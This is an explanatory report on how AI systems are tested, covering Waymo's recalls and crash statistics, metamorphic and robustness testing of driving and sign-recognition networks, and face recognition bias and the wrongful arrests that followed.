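The problem came back in the autumn, when Waymo's cars were involved in eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese report on the filings, attributes the first eight to a failure to recognise lanes closed by cones, patrol cars or work vehicles. Waymo had limited its freeway driving on 6 November to keep cars away from closed lanes, so the incidents on 9 November showed that this first measure had also failed. California then banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and the company withdrew from freeways nationwide. On 30 November it was still working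 on a final remedy.

The recall over hand signals followed a crash on 8 May, which AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) describes based on Waymo's filing. An officer directing traffic signalled a taxi to stop, and it did. Crossing traffic then hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the taxi drove forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind an obstruction. According to Tiền Phong, the software stopped following the officer's command while the officer was out of view. In Tempe, Uber's software similarly discarded information it had already collected.

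| Recall | What happened | Did the software detect the hazard? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | Taxis slowed or stopped, then passed the bus | Yes | Software update, now under review |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | A taxi slowed, then drove into flood water | Yes | Limits by weather and location, with a final remedy to follow |
| Freeway construction zones, June 2026 | 13 entries into closed ramps or lanes | No in Phoenix, unclear in the Bay Area | Software update and changes to operations |
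| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 11 incidents | Apparently not, in at least eight | No freeway driving while Waymo works on a remedy |
| Police hand signals, November 2026 | A taxi obeyed a stop signal, then drove on | Yes, but it did not retain the command | Software update |

In the school bus, flood and hand-signal cases, more training pictures of buses, water or police officers would probably not have helped, because recognising them was not the problem. But this conclusion relies mostly on Waymo's own account of what its software detected. Someone who only sees a taxi drive past a bus cannot tell whether the software failed to recognise the bus or recognised it and drove on anyway.

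### Waymo's crash rates against human drivers

Waymo publishes its safety record as a percentage reduction in crashes compared with human drivers. In May 2025 it reported 81% fewer injury-causing crashes over 50 million miles, according to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Waymo recalls 1,200 self-driving cars following minor collisions*. By December, when its cars had driven more than 100 million miles, it claimed 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer with injured pedestrians, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). By November 2026 it was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes. These percentages cover different kinds of crash, so they do not form a trend.

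Each figure comes from dividing Waymo's crashes per mile by an estimate for human drivers, called the benchmark. If people had 4 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo had 0.76 (both numbers invented), the ratio would be 0.19 and the reduction 81%. The benchmark is difficult to estimate. It has to come from similar roads, since crash rates differ between city streets and freeways, and Waymo has only recently begun to carry large numbers of passengers on freeways. It also has to include the same kinds of crashes. People often don't report minor collisions, while Waymo's cars record theirs. Unless the analyst corrects for this, human drivers look safer than they are.

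Waymo chooses the benchmark and makes the comparison itself, which is a reason for caution, but it publishes data that others can download and check. NPR names two independent analyses, by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI, that support the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. A fairly large error in the benchmark also would not eliminate an advantage of 80% or 90%. If the true human rate in the invented example were 2 instead of 4, the reduction would still be 62%.

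Critics object more to what the figures omit. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, describes a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 that disabled traffic lights. Waymo's cars are supposed to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but many stood still, and there were too few remote staff to help them all. They stopped for two minutes or longer nearly 1,600 times that day. One held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, the kind of delay that could be fatal but would not count towards a crash rate.

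The same is true of the school bus incidents. Waymo linked 12 citations from a period of about seven weeks to the August release. At two million miles a week, that is one citation per 1.2 million miles. None of the incidents involved a collision, so they added nothing to the crash rate. Even if a taxi had injured a child, one injury crash over 100 million miles would have raised the injury crash rate by only 0.01 per million miles.

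A crash rate shows whether replacing human drivers with Waymo's cars on the same trips would lead to fewer crashes. That may be what matters most to a city deciding whether to allow the service, but a parent at a bus stop wants to know how likely the next taxi is to stop. Estimating that requires dividing the number of illegal passes by the number of stopped school buses the taxis met, not by total mileage.

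Errors in a fleet are also more closely linked than errors by human drivers. If a software fault makes one taxi drive past a bus, every taxi with the same release may do so in the same circumstances. Waymo can update all its cars within days, while no city can retrain its human drivers in that time. But a faulty update spreads just as quickly, as the August release did.

### How many failure-free trials are enough

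The evidence for a fix usually takes the form of a stretch of use without failures. Suppose that a car fails to stop for a school bus with probability p at each encounter, and that the encounters are independent. The chance of n encounters without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%, because with any higher p such a clean record would be even less likely:

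(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This rule gave the bound for Uber's 560,000 miles.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the research organisation RAND, used this reasoning in *Driving to Safety* to calculate how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. The US rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so p is 0.0000000109 per mile. The cars would therefore have to drive 3/p, or 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

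A car exactly as safe as a human driver would cause three deaths over that distance on average, and would have only a 5% chance of causing none, so its developer would almost certainly fail this test. Measuring the death rate takes far longer than putting a limit on it. To estimate the rate to within 20%, with 95% confidence, a developer needs data on about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles.

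Waymo's fleet passed 100 million miles in July 2025. At two million miles a week, the fleet would reach 275 million in about March 2027, probably sooner because it has grown. But those miles are spread over successive software releases. The August 2025 release had driven perhaps 15 million miles before Waymo replaced it. The 100 million miles driven before that release gave no indication of how it would behave near a school bus.

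Tests with school buses require far smaller numbers. To show that a taxi fails to stop in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters, Waymo would need 3/0.001 = 3,000 encounters without a failure (2,995 by the exact formula). A large fleet might collect these within days during the school term. But a rate of 1 in 1,000 may not be good enough. If the fleet met 1,000 stopped buses each school day, it could meet this standard and still pass one illegally almost every day. Showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 encounters without a failure.

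The rule applies only when there have been no failures. After one failure, the upper bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and after five it is about 10.5/n. If the five incidents that Austin reported in November 2025 had been the only ones after the update, Waymo would have needed about 10,500 encounters to support a claim that its failure rate was below 1 in 1,000.

The number of encounters with stopped school buses is therefore the most useful figure Waymo could provide. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) required Waymo to state this number for every car. Waymo's recall notice contains citations and dates but no such count, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it.

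It is also generous to assume that the encounters are independent. Three thousand encounters on the same few streets on clear mornings would provide little evidence about how the taxi responds to a bus it approaches from a side street, as in Atlanta. Scenario tests of such approaches, repeated with each new release, can help provide that evidence.

### What recalls and crash reports can show

The recall system developed around defective parts. When a manufacturer replaces a defective airbag, the share of cars with the new part is a fair measure of progress. This share is of little use for Waymo's software, because Waymo owns all the cars and had installed the November update on every one before it filed the recall. Its May 2025 recall, over 16 low-speed collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers, also came about five months after the fix. Waymo has described such a recall as notice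 that it intends to fix the software, and the recall does not take the cars off the road.

A recall requires the manufacturer to describe the defect publicly and establishes which cars had the faulty software, which version replaced it and when. It does not by itself show that the cars now behave correctly. The only information about testing in the school bus notice is that Waymo deployed the fix "following successful validation", with no number of test runs or failure rate. NHTSA does not approve vehicle systems before their release, and its first check of a recall is largely of the paperwork. When Waymo filed the flood recall without a final remedy, NHTSA (2026) acknowledged the recall and required an amended report describing one.

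To reopen a matter, as it did with the school bus query, NHTSA needs evidence that the problem has continued. Its Standing General Order 2021-01 requires companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, but not cases where a taxi passes a school bus without hitting anyone, so crash reports could not have supplied that evidence. NHTSA's request to Waymo has separate instructions for incidents that are reportable under the order and for traffic violations that are not. The bus cases came to light through television news, Waymo's own monitoring and cameras that the Austin district had mounted on its buses. A city without cameras on its school buses would have recorded fewer violations, even if taxis there had passed buses just as often.

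Even when there is a collision, the report may not explain its cause. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), a copy of an Austin report, probably describes the hand-signal crash. It gives the taxi's speed as 8 mph, records damage but no reported injury, and states that police were directing traffic when the taxi stopped and then drove into the intersection. The day and street names are blanked out. Waymo's explanation that the software had dropped the officer's command became public with the recall, six months after the crash.

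A reported crash can also leave it unclear whether the car was driving safely. In January 2026 a Waymo taxi struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough for a street near a school at drop-off time, including its speed and its intended behaviour before the impact. Driving too fast past a school generates no crash report if the car doesn't hit anyone.

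To check the school bus fix properly, NHTSA would need a record of every encounter with a stopped bus since November 2025, sorted by software release and marked as a correct stop or an illegal pass. The record would also have to show when a remote assistant had intervened, because a software update can't be expected to correct a person's wrong answer. Waymo's cars collect the underlying data, but Waymo would be counting its own failures. Austin's bus cameras offer an independent check. If they show illegal passes that are missing from Waymo's count, NHTSA can estimate how many others Waymo has missed.

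## Altered road signs and generated road scenes as tests

Waymo did not learn that its taxis would pass school buses until they had done so on public roads. To find faults before release, developers can test driving software on many new scenes, which they make by altering real images or generating new ones. Judging whether the software responded correctly to each image takes much more work than making the image.

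### The oracle problem in driving

An oracle is anything that gives a tester the right output for an input, such as a label, a specification or an expert. On a test track, the tester can check whether the car collides with something. When a neural network turns a single camera image into a steering angle, there is no collision to check, so the tester needs an oracle to give the right angle.

For recorded driving, the correct steering angle comes from the human driver, whose steering is recorded at each moment. But if a tester adds fog to the image, nobody has driven through that foggy scene. Labelling a million such images at ten seconds each would take one person about 2,800 hours, and the labels would be poor, since few people can look at a photograph and name a steering angle in degrees. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) add in *DeepTest* that there is usually no single correct angle, because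 a car can safely tolerate small variations. They also considered a full specification infeasible, because it would have to reproduce the logic of a human driver.

### Metamorphic testing, step by step

Metamorphic testing replaces the missing right answer with a rule that connects two outputs. For example, a tester who does not know the sine of 37.2 degrees can still check that a program gives the same number with the opposite sign for −37.2 degrees. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepRoad*, write such a rule, called a metamorphic relation, as

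p(f_I(i)) = f_O(p(i))

Here p is the program, i is an input, f_I is the change that the tester makes to the input, and f_O is the change that should follow in the output. For the sine, both functions reverse the sign. For rain on a road, f_I adds the rain and f_O leaves the steering angle as it was. In practice the tester allows a tolerance:

1. The tester runs the network on a recorded image. Suppose it steers 4 degrees to the left.
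2. The tester adds rain to the image without moving the road, the lane markings or the other cars.
3. The network processes the rainy image.
4. The tester compares the two angles. With a tolerance of 10 degrees, 7 degrees to the left passes. If the network steers 9 degrees to the right, the difference is 13 degrees and the test fails.

Testers did not need to know the correct steering angle. If the relation is valid, a failure shows that at least one of the two outputs is wrong, though not which one. But a network that would steer off the road in both images can still pass. A tight tolerance for differences between the two outputs produces false alarms, while a loose one misses faults.

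### DeepXplore, DeepTest and DeepRoad

The earliest of these tools compared networks with one another. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, trained three versions of a steering network designed by the chip maker Nvidia. If two of them steer left and the other steers right, at least one is wrong. Their program starts from an ordinary image and repeatedly adjusts it to increase the difference between the networks' outputs. In the main driving experiment, the program could only lighten or darken the whole image. From 2,000 starting images, it found between 1,720 and 1,930 inputs per network that made the networks disagree. In one example, a network correctly steered left on the original image but steered right, into a guardrail, when the image was slightly darker.

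This method cannot find an error that all the networks share. Shared errors were likely because the three networks had similar designs and were trained on the same videos, which the online school Udacity had released for a self-driving competition. The counts also overstate the number of separate faults. Pei and colleagues warn that tiny changes to one failing image can produce many more failures with the same cause.

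DeepTest needs only one network, because it uses metamorphic relations. Tian and colleagues tested the networks that had placed second, third and sixth in the Udacity competition, called Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch. They applied nine kinds of change to the images, including blur, rotation, fog and rain. Their relation compares the network's angle on the altered image, θₜ, with the human driver's angle on the original, θ̂:

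(θ̂ − θₜ)² ≤ λ × MSE

MSE is the network's mean squared error on unaltered images, and λ sets the tolerance. With λ = 5, the networks violated the relation 6,339 times, including 4,448 in fog and 741 in rain. The researchers checked these cases by hand, a process they called subjective, and judged 130 (about 2%) to be false alarms.

The totals depend heavily on the tolerance. For rain, the count falls from 6,133 at λ = 1 to 63 at λ = 10. The formula also gives a worse network more leeway, because the network's own error is on the right-hand side. On the paper's scale, where 1 stands for the maximum angle of 25 degrees, Rambo's error of 0.05 allows it to be wrong by 12.5 degrees at λ = 5, while Epoch's error of 0.10 allows almost 18 degrees. The counts are therefore a poor basis for ranking the networks, but they are more useful for finding one network's weak spots. Rambo, for example, accounted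 for 4,112 of the 4,448 fog violations.

Tian and colleagues then retrained Epoch with some of the altered images. Its error on other foggy images fell from 0.18 to 0.10. But those images had the same artificial fog as the training images, so the network may have improved less in real fog.

Zhang and colleagues objected that DeepTest's weather looked unrealistic. DeepTest drew rain as lines over the picture, but real rain also wets the lens and blurs the view. When a network fails on such a picture, the cause may be a fault in the network or a bad test. For DeepRoad, they used a generative adversarial network, in which one part makes images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. They trained it on sunny Udacity images and YouTube videos of heavy snow and hard rain, then used it to redraw the sunny images in both kinds of weather. The table shows how many images made each network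 change its steering angle by more than the tolerance.

| Network | Snow, 10° tolerance | Snow, 40° tolerance | Rain, 10° tolerance | Rain, 40° tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 11,635 | 10,239 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Chauffeur | 4,839 | 653 | 710 | 71 |
| Rwightman | 334 | 14 | 656 | 0 |

Rwightman had ranked below the other two in the Udacity competition but was the most stable here, a difference that accuracy on sunny roads had not shown. Oddly, Autumn's count in rain is the same at both tolerances, which suggests that the network broke down on the generated images in general, not just on difficult scenes. Zhang and colleagues thought this might be because Autumn makes no use of earlier images. But Autumn does calculate motion between successive images, and a generator that redraws each image separately could create false motion between them. In that case, some of the failures would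 come from the test. The researchers judged by eye that the generated weather was realistic, which would not reveal false motion.

### Does neuron coverage predict faults?

Programmers often measure how thorough their tests are by code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run. This doesn't work for neural networks. Pei and colleagues found that ten random images ran every line of code in their driving networks but activated less than 4% of the neurons, the small computing units that make up a network. They proposed neuron coverage instead:

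neuron coverage = neurons activated by at least one test input / all neurons

Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a set level on at least one test image. Faults could go unnoticed in parts of the network that ordinary test images rarely activate, so DeepTest used coverage to decide which combinations of image changes to keep. This raised coverage in one part of Chauffeur, a driving model, from 46% to 88%.

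Later studies mostly found that higher coverage does not mean better fault detection. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests that this is because inputs that fool a network exist almost everywhere in the regions that coverage measures define. A program that searches for failures will therefore find them whether or not it raises coverage, so the tools' success probably came from the search.

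*Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) tested the link directly. In one experiment, the researchers assembled 200 test sets of 1,000 images each for a network that classifies small photographs. They compared each set's coverage with its share of adversarial images, which are images altered to fool the network. A useful measure should rise with that share, but the correlation for an elaborate variant of neuron coverage was −0.54. Five other coverage measures showed no moderate or strong positive correlation either.

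*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) summarises two further studies from 2020 that compared coverage with gradient-based attacks. These attacks calculate how to change the pixels to increase the network's error. Yan and colleagues found that a coverage-driven tool was less effective than such an attack, and that models did not improve as coverage rose. Harel-Canada and colleagues found that modifying an attack to raise coverage as well made it worse.

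The 2022 paper repeated Yan's comparison and confirmed that the coverage-driven tools were less effective. But retraining a network on the gradient-based examples did not repair the faults that the coverage-driven tools had found. The tools therefore seem to find some faults that the attacks miss, which is a good reason to use both. Coverage of 90% is still not evidence that a network is safe. Researchers continue to propose and dispute new versions of the coverage measure. *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) critically reviews one that works layer by layer.

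### Stickers on stop signs

Rain and fog are natural variation, but an attacker can also alter the road itself. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) uses traffic sign recognition to illustrate two kinds of attack. Poisoning attacks corrupt the data a system learns from, while adversarial attacks give a working system targeted false inputs.

The best-known adversarial example, which BSI also cites, comes from a 2018 experiment by Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues. They calculated where to put a few black and white stickers on a stop sign so that a classifier would mistake it for a different sign. The attack worked from a range of distances and angles, and in video from a moving car. The right answer in such a test is clear, because a stop sign with stickers is still a stop sign and a human driver would stop. But the researchers had trained the classifier themselves, so the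 experiment did not show that a production car would fail to stop.

In a study for NDSS 2025, a computer security conference, Wang and colleagues tested published attacks on the traffic sign recognition of cars that people can buy. Some attacks worked reliably against a particular function in a particular system, but they did not generalise, and overall success was much lower than laboratory results had suggested.

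One likely reason is that commercial systems often store a sign in memory after detecting it. Suppose that a car takes 60 images as it approaches a stop sign with stickers on it, that the classifier misclassifies the sign in 95% of them, and that one correct reading is enough for the car to store the sign. If the errors are independent, the attack would succeed on only 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%, of approaches. Real errors are not independent, because successive images look alike, so the attack would probably succeed more often. Storing signs can also help an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there, since a single false reading could be enough.

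### The German procedure for testing sign recognition

Carmakers also need to know how well sign recognition works despite ordinary wear, weather and poor camera angles. *Robustness testing of AI systems* (Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) describes a BSI procedure for testing this. The tester lists changes that might affect a sign's image on the road and sets a limit for each, such as a rotation of up to 15 degrees. For each test image that the network classifies correctly, the tester then searches within that limit for a version that it gets wrong. The robustness score is the share of these images for which the search finds no error. A score of 86.5% for rotation means the tester found that the network misread the other 13.5% at some rotation within the limit. Finally, the tester looks for patterns in the failures, such as direct sunlight, and uses them to improve the training data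 and add new tests.

The tester has to check that each change leaves the correct answer the same. The researchers mirrored only signs that keep their meaning when flipped, because a mirrored "turn left" sign means "turn right."

The procedure was applied to two networks, using a public set of German road signs with 12,630 test images in 43 classes. The networks' ordinary accuracy was 99.0% and 97.4%. Both scored at least 93.9% for random noise, rotation and uniform changes in brightness. When the search could change every pixel slightly and independently, about half of the images remained robust for the less accurate network and almost none for the more accurate one.

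The scores also fell sharply when the tests became more realistic. Signs often stand partly in shadow, so the researchers lightened some parts of the image and darkened others. Both networks performed much worse with this than with a uniform change. A developer who ran only the standard brightness test would have concluded that the networks handled changes in light well. Stickers on signs are also common in cities, and both networks performed very badly when the researchers added a single sticker to the image of the sign.

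Berghoff and colleagues had trained both networks with limited resources and expected the networks in production cars to be more robust. The two networks' scores are therefore weak evidence about any car on the road, but a carmaker could apply the same procedure to its own network. The researchers thought the available methods for proving robustness could not handle networks as large as those used in practice. They wanted standard test criteria for safety-critical uses and compulsory checks that developers meet them.

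### Testing several changes at once

A real sign may be tilted, dirty and badly lit at the same time. The German researchers found that one of their networks scored 94.7% when they shifted the image and 93.0% when they changed its scale, but 85.5% when they did both. That is lower than the score of about 88.1% (0.947 × 0.930) expected if the two kinds of failure were independent.

The number of combinations grows quickly, as in scenario-based testing. Three kinds of change with six levels each, counting "no change" as a level, give 6³ = 216 combinations, and a fourth kind raises the total to 1,296. Each combination may require a run on thousands of images.

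*TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed by running only some of the tests and predicting the results of the rest. With three kinds of change, it runs the 91 combinations that involve at most two of them. It then trains a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict accuracy for the 125 combinations that involve all three. It also ends a test early once the accuracy has settled. On the German road signs, this reduced the number of times the network had to classify an image from 2.7 million to about 458,000. The researchers tried the method on five tasks, including one that used text with typos and replaced words.

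Arif and colleagues report an average error of less than 7% for estimates that cover groups of combinations. The error was larger where it matters most, reaching about 11 percentage points in the group where all three changes were severe, in which the program had run no tests. These estimates are accurate enough to show a developer where to test next. But if a safety requirement sets a minimum accuracy of 80%, a network with 70% accuracy could appear to meet it. They suggest running some tests with three changes if the developer suspects complicated interactions, and such tests did improve the predictions.

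Combined changes can also make an image unrecognisable, and a wrong answer is then not evidence of how the network would perform on a real road. The researchers tried to filter out such images with a score for how far altered images differ from the originals. This only partly worked, because some images were recognisable and others with the same score were not. Someone who knows the application still has to look at examples and choose the cutoff score.

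### From a failed test to a failed car

DeepTest and DeepRoad used recorded images that follow the human driver's route regardless of how the network steers. A single wrong angle may last only a fraction of a second before the next image corrects it, while a series of wrong angles would take the car out of its lane. The tests can therefore fail a network for a harmless error, and they can also miss a dangerous one. A network that always steers 8 degrees too far to the right in the rain passes every test with a tolerance of 10 degrees, but it could soon leave the lane. A simulator in which each new image depends on how the network has just steered can show whether such errors would take the car out of its lane.

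Other parts of the car also affect the outcome. A misread stop sign may do no harm if the car has a map that shows the junction. In Tempe, the car detected Elaine Herzberg but still hit her. Developers can run enough image tests to find thousands of possible failures, but they then need to repeat a sample of them with the complete software, in simulation or on a closed track. The share that leads to a dangerous manoeuvre would show how much the original count matters.

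The relation a test checks can also be wrong. Fog does not move the road, so the steering angle should stay about the same, but the car should slow down. Tian and colleagues expected their approach to extend readily from steering to braking and acceleration, but a test that required the same speed in fog would fail a car for slowing down and pass one that did not. It would be better to require that the car drive no faster in fog than in clear weather, but a car that slowed only from 60 mph to 59 would still pass. To set a stricter limit, someone has to decide what speed is safe in that fog.

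## Face recognition tests by demographic group and the wrongful arrests

Face recognition is easier to test than driving, because a tester with labelled photographs knows whether two of them show the same person, while a tester who adds fog to a road scene has no easy way to know the correct steering angle. Researchers have therefore measured face recognition errors on millions of faces. But the published error rates explain only part of how these systems have led to wrongful arrests. By June 2026, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had counted at least 15 people whom US police wrongly arrested after a face search returned the wrong person.

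### From a photograph to a match

A face recognition program finds the face in a photograph and converts it into a vector, a long list of numbers. Its developers train it to produce similar vectors for photographs of the same person and different vectors for different people. To compare two photographs, the program calculates a similarity score from their vectors. Each vendor defines its own scale for this score, according to *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, NIST's study of demographic differences (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019). The score is not a probability, so 93 out of 100 does not mean a 93% chance that the photographs show the same person.

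Verification checks one claimed identity. For example, a phone compares the face in front of it with its owner's and unlocks if the similarity score reaches a threshold. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people whose score reaches the threshold.

Identification searches a database for an unknown person. The program compares the search image with every stored face and returns the candidates that reach the threshold. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people who are not in the database that still return a candidate. If each comparison has a false match rate p, the database holds N faces and the comparisons are independent, this rate is

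1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Suppose p is 0.00003, or about one false match in 33,000 comparisons. That may be good enough for a phone, but a search of 1,000 faces would return a wrong candidate 3% of the time, and a search of 100,000 faces 95% of the time. In a database of 1.6 million, each search would produce an average of 48 false matches. Searches therefore need a much stricter threshold than phones. The formula doesn't fit every product, since some search programs do more than repeat single comparisons. Grother and colleagues found several whose false positive rate hardly changed with database size.

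Police investigators often use no threshold. The program returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, perhaps 50, however low their scores. In this mode the false positive identification rate is 100%, because every search for someone who is not in the database returns innocent people.

An officer, however, needs to know how likely the top candidate is to be the culprit. In an invented example, police run 1,000 searches, the culprit is in the database in 400 of them, and the program ranks him first in 95% of those 400. The top candidate is then the culprit in 380 searches and an innocent person in the other 620, even though the vendor could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy.

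### Gender Shades and the 2019 NIST study

The best-known finding about demographic bias in this field comes from *Gender Shades*, in which Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that classify a face as male or female, a different task from face recognition. They found that 79.6% and 86.2% of the people in two standard collections of test photographs had lighter skin. As with the chest X-rays in the first section, a program could score well on average on such a collection while failing on the smaller group. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore assembled a more balanced set of photographs of parliamentarians from three African and three European countries. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

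The three companies released new versions, and when Raji and Buolamwini retested them for a 2019 paper, the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. This suggests that the companies could have found and reduced much of the problem earlier by testing each group separately.

Grother and colleagues objected that people widely cited studies of gender classifiers as evidence against face recognition, which those studies had not tested. A gender classifier chooses between two labels for one photograph, while a recognition program decides whether two photographs show the same person. A program could misjudge a woman's sex and still tell her apart from every other woman in a database. NIST designed its study to measure whether recognition had comparable problems.

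The 2019 NIST report *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3: Demographic Effects* covered 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers and used 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from US mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings. Grother and colleagues kept each algorithm's threshold the same for everyone, as operators normally do, and compared error rates by sex, age, and race or country of birth. Many academic studies had instead adjusted the threshold to give every group the same false positive rate, which hides the most important difference between groups, how often each gets false positives at the same threshold.

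False positive rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. In one-to-one comparisons of good-quality application photographs, they were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms developed in China had low rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that training data is one cause. Women had false positive rates two to five times as high as men's, and rates were also higher for children and the elderly.

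False negative rates usually varied by a factor of less than three between demographic groups. In the mugshots, they were lowest for Black people, but in the lower-quality border photographs, they were higher for people born in Africa and the Caribbean. The mugshots came from a standardised photographic setup, so better photography may prevent some of these errors.

NIST tested database searches with 1.6 million mugshots. It found higher false positive rates for African American women, though not with every algorithm. Some of the most accurate search algorithms, including one from the French company Idemia, had no detectable difference in false positive rates between groups.

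The Security Industry Association (2020), which represents vendors, replied that only four of 116 algorithms tested on mugshots had a false match rate above 1% for any demographic group. This is a fair point about unlocking phones, where a hundredfold difference between two tiny rates may have little effect, but it is weak reassurance about searches. If the 1% refers to single comparisons, an algorithm with a rate of 0.1% would still produce 1,600 false matches in a search of 1.6 million faces.

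The formula above shows how a search magnifies a difference in false match rates between groups. Suppose a shop has a watchlist of 1,000 faces, and its threshold gives a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 for one group and 1 in 1,000 for another. If everyone on the list belongs to the same group as the customer, the shop will falsely flag about 1% of innocent customers from the first group and 63% from the second. In a real case, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, regulators banned the US pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition in its stores for five years, noting higher false positive rates in stores that served mainly Black and Asian communities.

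### NIST's current results

NIST still tests the algorithms that developers send it and publishes results by demographic group in *FRTE Demographics*, a public table last updated in March 2025. It sets each algorithm's threshold to give an overall false match rate of 0.00003. It then measures the rate separately for 50 groups, formed from five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes, by comparing people within the same group. These pairs are harder to tell apart than random ones, because two 70-year-old women from the same region look more alike than a young man and an old woman. The table gives each algorithm's lowest and highest group rates and the ratio between them.

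The table covers one-to-one comparisons, and NIST warns that some search algorithms need separate tests. Accuracy has clearly improved overall. In his slides, NIST's Patrick Grother shows broad, lasting gains in one US developer's products between 2017 and 2026, but he also warns of the risk that agencies keep using old algorithms. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that its algorithm had achieved top performance in NIST's latest search test. A vendor can accurately report such a result while its customers still use a version that is years old.

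Accuracy also depends on the photographs. NIST's 2019 study used no images from video surveillance, which police often have to rely on. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* cites older NIST tests in which 233 of 503 algorithms were more than 99% accurate on carefully posed photographs, but none reached 99% on unposed ones, in which the face may be turned away or partly hidden. The change from posed to unposed photographs is a distribution shift that police can expect whenever they search with a frame from a security camera.

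### Accredited tests against masks and photographs

The people in NIST's recognition tests were not trying to fool the program. An attacker might show a phone's camera a photograph or video of the owner, or wear a mask of the owner's face. Engineers call these presentation attacks, and ISO/IEC 30107-3 is the international standard for testing whether a system detects them.

The tester sorts attacks into species, each made with the same method and materials, such as silicone masks or photographs printed on paper. For each species, the tester measures the share of attacks that the system accepts as genuine, called the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER). The tester also measures the share of genuine users' attempts that the system rejects as attacks, called the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER). Both rates are needed because a system that rejected everyone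 would have an APCER of zero.

The laboratory looks at the species of attack that the system detects least well, because an attacker will use whatever works best. Suppose a system stops all 150 printed photographs and all 150 videos on a screen, but only 120 of 150 silicone masks. Its average APCER is 6.7%, but an attacker with a silicone mask gets through 20% of the time.

ISO/IEC 30107-3 specifies how to test and report, but sets no pass mark. Certification schemes and laboratories choose their own limits, usually with separate levels for cheap attacks and for those that take more money, time and skill. Accreditation means an official body has checked the laboratory's competence, not approved the product. A claim that a product "complies with ISO/IEC 30107-3" is therefore hard to interpret without the level, the attack species and both error rates.

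A pass applies only to the version and device the laboratory tested and the attacks it tried. Even if none of 150 attacks succeeds, the rule from the Waymo section gives a 95% upper bound of 3/150, or 2%, on their success rate, and an attacker may be able to try more than once. The test does not cover masks made from new materials or injection attacks, in which someone bypasses the camera and feeds a fake video into the software. A system that detects every mask may still confuse two living people, which the recognition tests measure separately.

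Despite these limits, this is a good example of formal testing against an adversary. Testers have to state which attacks they tried and how much effort the attacks took, and buyers can compare two products on the same terms.

### The wrongful arrests

In the US arrests, police searched a database, received a candidate and arrested the wrong person. Nobody used a mask or photograph to trick the system. The ACLU had counted at least 15 such arrests by 10 June 2026, the day it sued on behalf of Robert Dillon, according to Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition*.

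Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, were looking for a man who had tried to lure a girl out of a McDonald's in November 2023. According to Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026), the responding officer used his phone to photograph the security footage on a screen instead of obtaining a copy. A face recognition search with those photographs identified a man named Dillon, and a police report listed the match at 93% confidence. Dillon lived more than 300 miles away, but the restaurant's manager had recognised the suspect as a regular customer. Police had also checked number-plate readers and found no record of Dillon's vehicles in the area. They arrested him in August 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charge more than two months later.

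Jalil Richardson's case involved the sheriff's office in neighbouring Jacksonville, which had also run the search for Dillon. Investigators were looking for a man who had sold a stolen car, and Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* reports that the software flagged Richardson as an 85% match. He lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina, and time cards showed he was at work during the sale. He spent 33 days in jail in Charlotte and 53 in Jacksonville, and said he lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children.

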